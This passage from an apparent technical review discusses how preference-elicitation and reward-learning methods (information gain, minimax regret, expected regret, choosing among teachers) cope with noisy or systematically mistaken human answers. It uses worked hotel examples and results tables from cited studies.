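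Tang and colleagues' method looks for data that are informative, resemble the cases the system will face, and push the system's model in the right direction. Since the system can't observe the right direction, it trains a second model to fit the data while disagreeing with the first, and prefers questions on which the two disagree. The method beat plain information gain in three simulated tasks, none of which involved preferences.

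A much simpler protection is to assume that answers are noisier than they are. In one of Sloman and colleagues' curve-fitting tests, assuming ten times as much noise removed the disadvantage of choosing questions by information gain. The improvement was almost as large when the system kept its original questions, so nearly all of it came from interpreting the answers more cautiously. However, the system learns less from each answer this way, so it may need more of them. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) instead builds the caution into the information-gain score, by assuming an unfavourable departure from the model when choosing questions.

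How well each rule works also depends on the kind of noise. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people making moral choices, such as which patient should get a kidney. When people made mistakes mainly on close comparisons, choosing questions by information gain beat choosing them at random, even with a lot of noise. Always choosing the comparison estimated to be closest lost its advantage as the noise increased. When people's weights themselves varied from one question to the next, both methods did no better than random questions at nearly every noise level.

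Information gain also lost much of its advantage when people cared about many features that the model left out. When there were ten features to weigh and people changed their minds after 20 or 30 questions, information gain did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because the answers from before the change still influenced it.

People sometimes give different answers to the same moral question. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney-allocation study in which participants saw the same six comparisons on each of ten days. On some comparisons, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time, and their answers varied more on comparisons they found difficult.

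### How wrong can the model be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied systems that infer a person's reward function from her actions. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of her behaviour can cause a huge error in the inferred rewards. The proof relies on a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but deviates sharply at precisely the actions the system happens to observe. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

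They also proved a more reassuring result. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the average difference between the assumed and real behaviour. The condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. This can fail even in simple navigation problems.

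Hong and colleagues tested the result with ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft and often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The more closely the system's model matched behaviour learned from these participants, the more accurate the inferred reward was, and small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward. But accurate parameters don't guarantee good decisions. In some environments a small error in the reward makes a large difference to the results, so Hong and colleagues give no limit on the utility lost.

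It may be more important to know what kind of mistakes someone makes than how many. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did much more harm than switching between kinds that the system correctly identified. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice another one. A system that assumes she saw both will underestimate how much she wants the one she missed.

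These experiments either used information gain or inferred rewards from behaviour, so they don't measure how much utility EVOI or regret rules would lose. But EVOI uses the response model both to choose questions and to interpret answers, so it probably has the same problems.

### One wrong answer under minimax regret

In its basic form, minimax regret assumes that every answer is right. In the hotel example, suppose a guest has a w of 0.8, so hotel A is worth 8 to her, C is worth 6 and B is worth 2. The site asks "A or B?" and she clicks on B by mistake. The site rules out every w above 0.5 and recommends B, guaranteeing that she will lose at most 1, but she loses 6.

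If the site then asks "B or C?", she correctly says C. The site now puts her w between 0.4 and 0.5, where C is always the best hotel. It calculates a guaranteed regret of zero and stops asking, but she loses 2 because it has permanently ruled out her true w.

If a user has a 10% chance of answering each question wrongly, the chance of 12 correct answers in a row is 28%. In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) simulated users with that error rate choosing from 1,000 options. The table shows the average number of questions each method asked and how often it found the user's best option.

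| Attributes | Minimax regret, current solution | Bayesian value of information | Counting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 questions, 60% | 12.1 questions, 97% | 10.7 questions, 100% |
| 4 | 7.8 questions, 34% | 17.9 questions, 99% | 22.2 questions, 100% |
| 5 | 11.9 questions, 34% | 26.5 questions, 97% | 30.4 questions, 97% |
| 6 | 16.7 questions, 28% | 35.9 questions, 100% | 35.9 questions, 100% |

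Minimax regret led to far fewer questions because it treated every answer as correct. The comparison is a little harsh on this rule, since choosing an option almost as good as the best counts as a failure.

Even correct answers can exclude the true utility function if the model has the wrong form. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives the example of a person who follows cumulative prospect theory when the system assumes a different theory, such as expected utility.

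### Making regret tolerate mistakes

One fix is to allow for a limited number of wrong answers. Suppose the hotel site assumes the guest may have made one mistake. After "B" and then "C", it can't rule out any w, because every value conflicts with at most one answer. So it asks "A or C?" and she says A. Now only values from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.6 to 1 conflict with at most one of her three answers. Hotel A has the lowest worst-case regret, 2, so the site recommends the right hotel.

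*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* suggests allowing a fixed share of answers to be wrong. Vayanos and colleagues' method also allows for inconsistent answers, and in their simulations regret rose only slightly when the real noise differed from the assumed noise. But an allowance that is too small can still rule out the person's true preferences, and if it is too large, the answers reveal very little.

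Escamocher and colleagues' own method, in the last column of the table, does not need a fixed allowance. It takes several thousand possible sets of weights and counts how many of the user's answers would be mistakes under each. It keeps the sets within two mistakes of the lowest count, and stops asking questions when they all agree on the best option. If users make independent mistakes 10% of the time, weights that disagree with the true ones on ten questions will have on average eight more mistakes than the true ones, so the method soon discards them. It took about 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 2.6 to 5.5 seconds for the Bayesian method. With four attributes and a larger sample of weights, it found the best option in all 100 runs at error rates up to 15%, and in 88 of 100 at 25%.

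Another repair replaces worst-case regret with expected regret. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, define the expected regret of choosing x instead of y as:

expected regret(x, y) = E[max(0, u(y) − u(x))]

Expected regret is the regret averaged over the system's current belief about the weights. For each option, the system finds the rival against which that option has the highest expected regret. It recommends the option for which this highest value is lowest, then asks the user to compare that option with its rival. This is the current-solution strategy with probabilities in place of strict limits. If w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, hotel C has an expected regret of 0.8 against either A or B, so the site asks "C or A?" or "C or B?" A wrong answer makes the true w less likely but doesn't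 rule it out.

This approach was tested on a problem of choosing from 100 items within a weight limit, with five objectives. The simulated users gave wrong answers 24% of the time. From the sixth question on, the recommendation was worth at least 95% as much as the best choice in three-quarters of the runs. A version with strict limits never got above 94%, and was at or below 90% in three-quarters of the runs. However, these users answered according to the same noise model that the system used, and each cared about only one of the objectives.

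### Random and systematic mistakes

These repairs all work best when mistakes are random, because later answers can then outweigh them. A *systematic* mistake has a lasting cause, such as a false belief or a hidden fact, so it tends to recur.

The table shows how several remedies perform on the original choice between A and B when 40% of answers are wrong. The figures are average gains over simply choosing A. In the last column, the people who are wrong are confident and would give the same answer every time, but the system treats their mistakes as random.

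| Remedy | Random mistakes | Systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask three times, and choose B only if she says "B" every time | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Offer "I don't know", if those who would have guessed use it | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Ask smaller questions, if these make random mistakes half as common | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Ask someone who is right 90% of the time | +2.0 | +2.0, or −1.0 if that person shares the mistake |
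| Choose A and let her switch later, at a cost of 2 | +2.4 | +2.4 if she notices, 0 if not |
| Choose a compromise that is always 4 worse than the better option | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In this example, the first three remedies fail completely against systematic mistakes because they make the system more confident in the same wrong answers. The others can still work because they use different evidence or need no answer.

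### "About equal" and "I don't know"

An "about equal" button lets people report a near tie instead of guessing. If hotel guests use it when A and B are within 2 of each other, the site can recommend C to those guests. That raises the expected utility after asking "A or B?" from 7.5 to 7.6, the same as if the site knew w exactly.

Questions should include "I don't know" as a separate answer for people who can't tell which option is better. In the example with 60% reliability, perhaps 20% of users know what they prefer and the other 80% guess at random. If the users who would guess say "I don't know" instead, the system can rely on the remaining answers, and the question's value rises from zero to 0.6.

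Both buttons depend on people recognising their own uncertainty. The user who sees a clean log after a hidden software failure has no reason to press either. People might also press "I don't know" to get through a tedious questionnaire, and the system would then lose answers they could have given.

### Smaller questions

A system can also break a complicated comparison into parts. It might ask how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth, then ask about noise separately, instead of asking the user to compare two complete flats. Bourdache and colleagues note that Vendrov and colleagues use partial comparisons, which mention only some of the attributes, to reduce the burden on users. Shubatt and Yang's experiments suggest that people should answer more reliably when they have fewer conflicting differences to weigh, but the user still has to trade rent against commuting time.

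Asking smaller questions and adding up the answers can make a consistent bias worse. Suppose the system estimates the value of 25 attributes separately, with a typical error of €10 on each. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is €50. If every estimate is €10 too high, the total is €250 too high.

An option's value may also not be the sum of its attributes' values. Someone deciding who should get a kidney might give more weight to a patient's dependants if the patient is young. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, a model that ignored such interactions became less accurate as the number of interactions increased. Asking about one attribute at a time would not reveal them, so the system should still ask about some complete options.

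### Choosing whom to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that when several people can answer the same question, the most reliable person isn't always the most informative. Suppose the system already knows that A is better than B, but not whether the gap is 1 or 3. A person who never makes mistakes will say "A" in both cases, so her answer reveals nothing about the gap. Someone who follows the logistic model with γ = 1 will say "B" 27% of the time if the gap is 1, and 5% of the time if it is 3. If he says "B", the chance that the gap is 1 rises from 50% to 85%. Someone who answers at random also reveals nothing about the gap.

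They tested this by simulating restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers whose γ ranged from 0 to 4. The system chose a teacher for each of 100 random comparisons. It learned the reward weights more accurately than when it always asked the most reliable teacher or picked one at random. It tended to ask reliable teachers first, to learn which restaurant was better, and noisier ones later, to learn how much better.

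The size of the gap matters only if it affects another decision. For a single choice between A and B, a more reliable answer is always at least as useful as a less reliable one. The system could also learn the size of the gap from a reliable person by asking whether she would still prefer A if it cost 2 more. Barnett and colleagues chose their questions at random, so the advantage of noisy teachers might be smaller in a system that can design its own questions.

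Their method also requires that every teacher's γ be known in advance and that mistakes follow the logistic model. If a distracted teacher gets 10% of questions wrong however large the gap is, his mistakes are no evidence of its size. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model systematic biases or teachers with different preferences.

Matching questions to people's expertise is a more promising way to deal with systematic mistakes. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) collect only one answer per item and choose who gives it so as to limit the worst expected error. Their method had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy in most of their tests, which included sorting warranty claims. They assume that people find an item harder when the system is less sure about it. That may be reasonable for warranty claims, but it fails for the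 dinner guests, who know whether they eat meat even when the system doesn't.

An expert can help if she sees something the user can't, such as a hidden software failure. But she can't say how much the user minds a long commute, so the system should ask her about the facts and the user about the trade-offs.

### Correcting a choice or avoiding the question

If people can correct an action afterwards, they can judge it from experience rather than prediction. REVOIR already counts a possible correction as a source of information, which lets it ask fewer questions. In the example with A and B, suppose the user can switch after trying an option but loses 2 by doing so. Following her unreliable answer then leaves her 0.2 worse off than choosing A, instead of 1.0, because each mistake means a loss of 2 rather than 10.

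Corrections can fix some systematic mistakes. A tenant who wrongly expected to enjoy a long train ride will find out within a week. But a correction helps only if the person notices the mistake while she can still change the decision, which isn't possible with most operations and many leases. Ahadi and colleagues describe related methods that spend part of the budget on repeating questions whose answers look wrong. Repeating a question can catch a slip, but the person may make the same systematic mistake again, and consistent mistakes may never look wrong.

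The last remedy is to skip the question and take the option with the lowest worst-case regret. For the hotel site, this means recommending C, which gives every guest a regret of at most 4. No biased answer can affect that choice. This remedy helps only if there is a good compromise. With just A and B, the worst-case regret is 10 for both, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

The compromise option in the last row of the table limits the user's loss to 4, but it is worse than A by 1 on average, the same amount the system loses by wrongly trusting her answer. Choosing it makes sense if a loss of 10 would be disastrous or the system has little confidence in its 70% estimate. The limit of 4 holds only if the system has the right attributes and the right range of weights.
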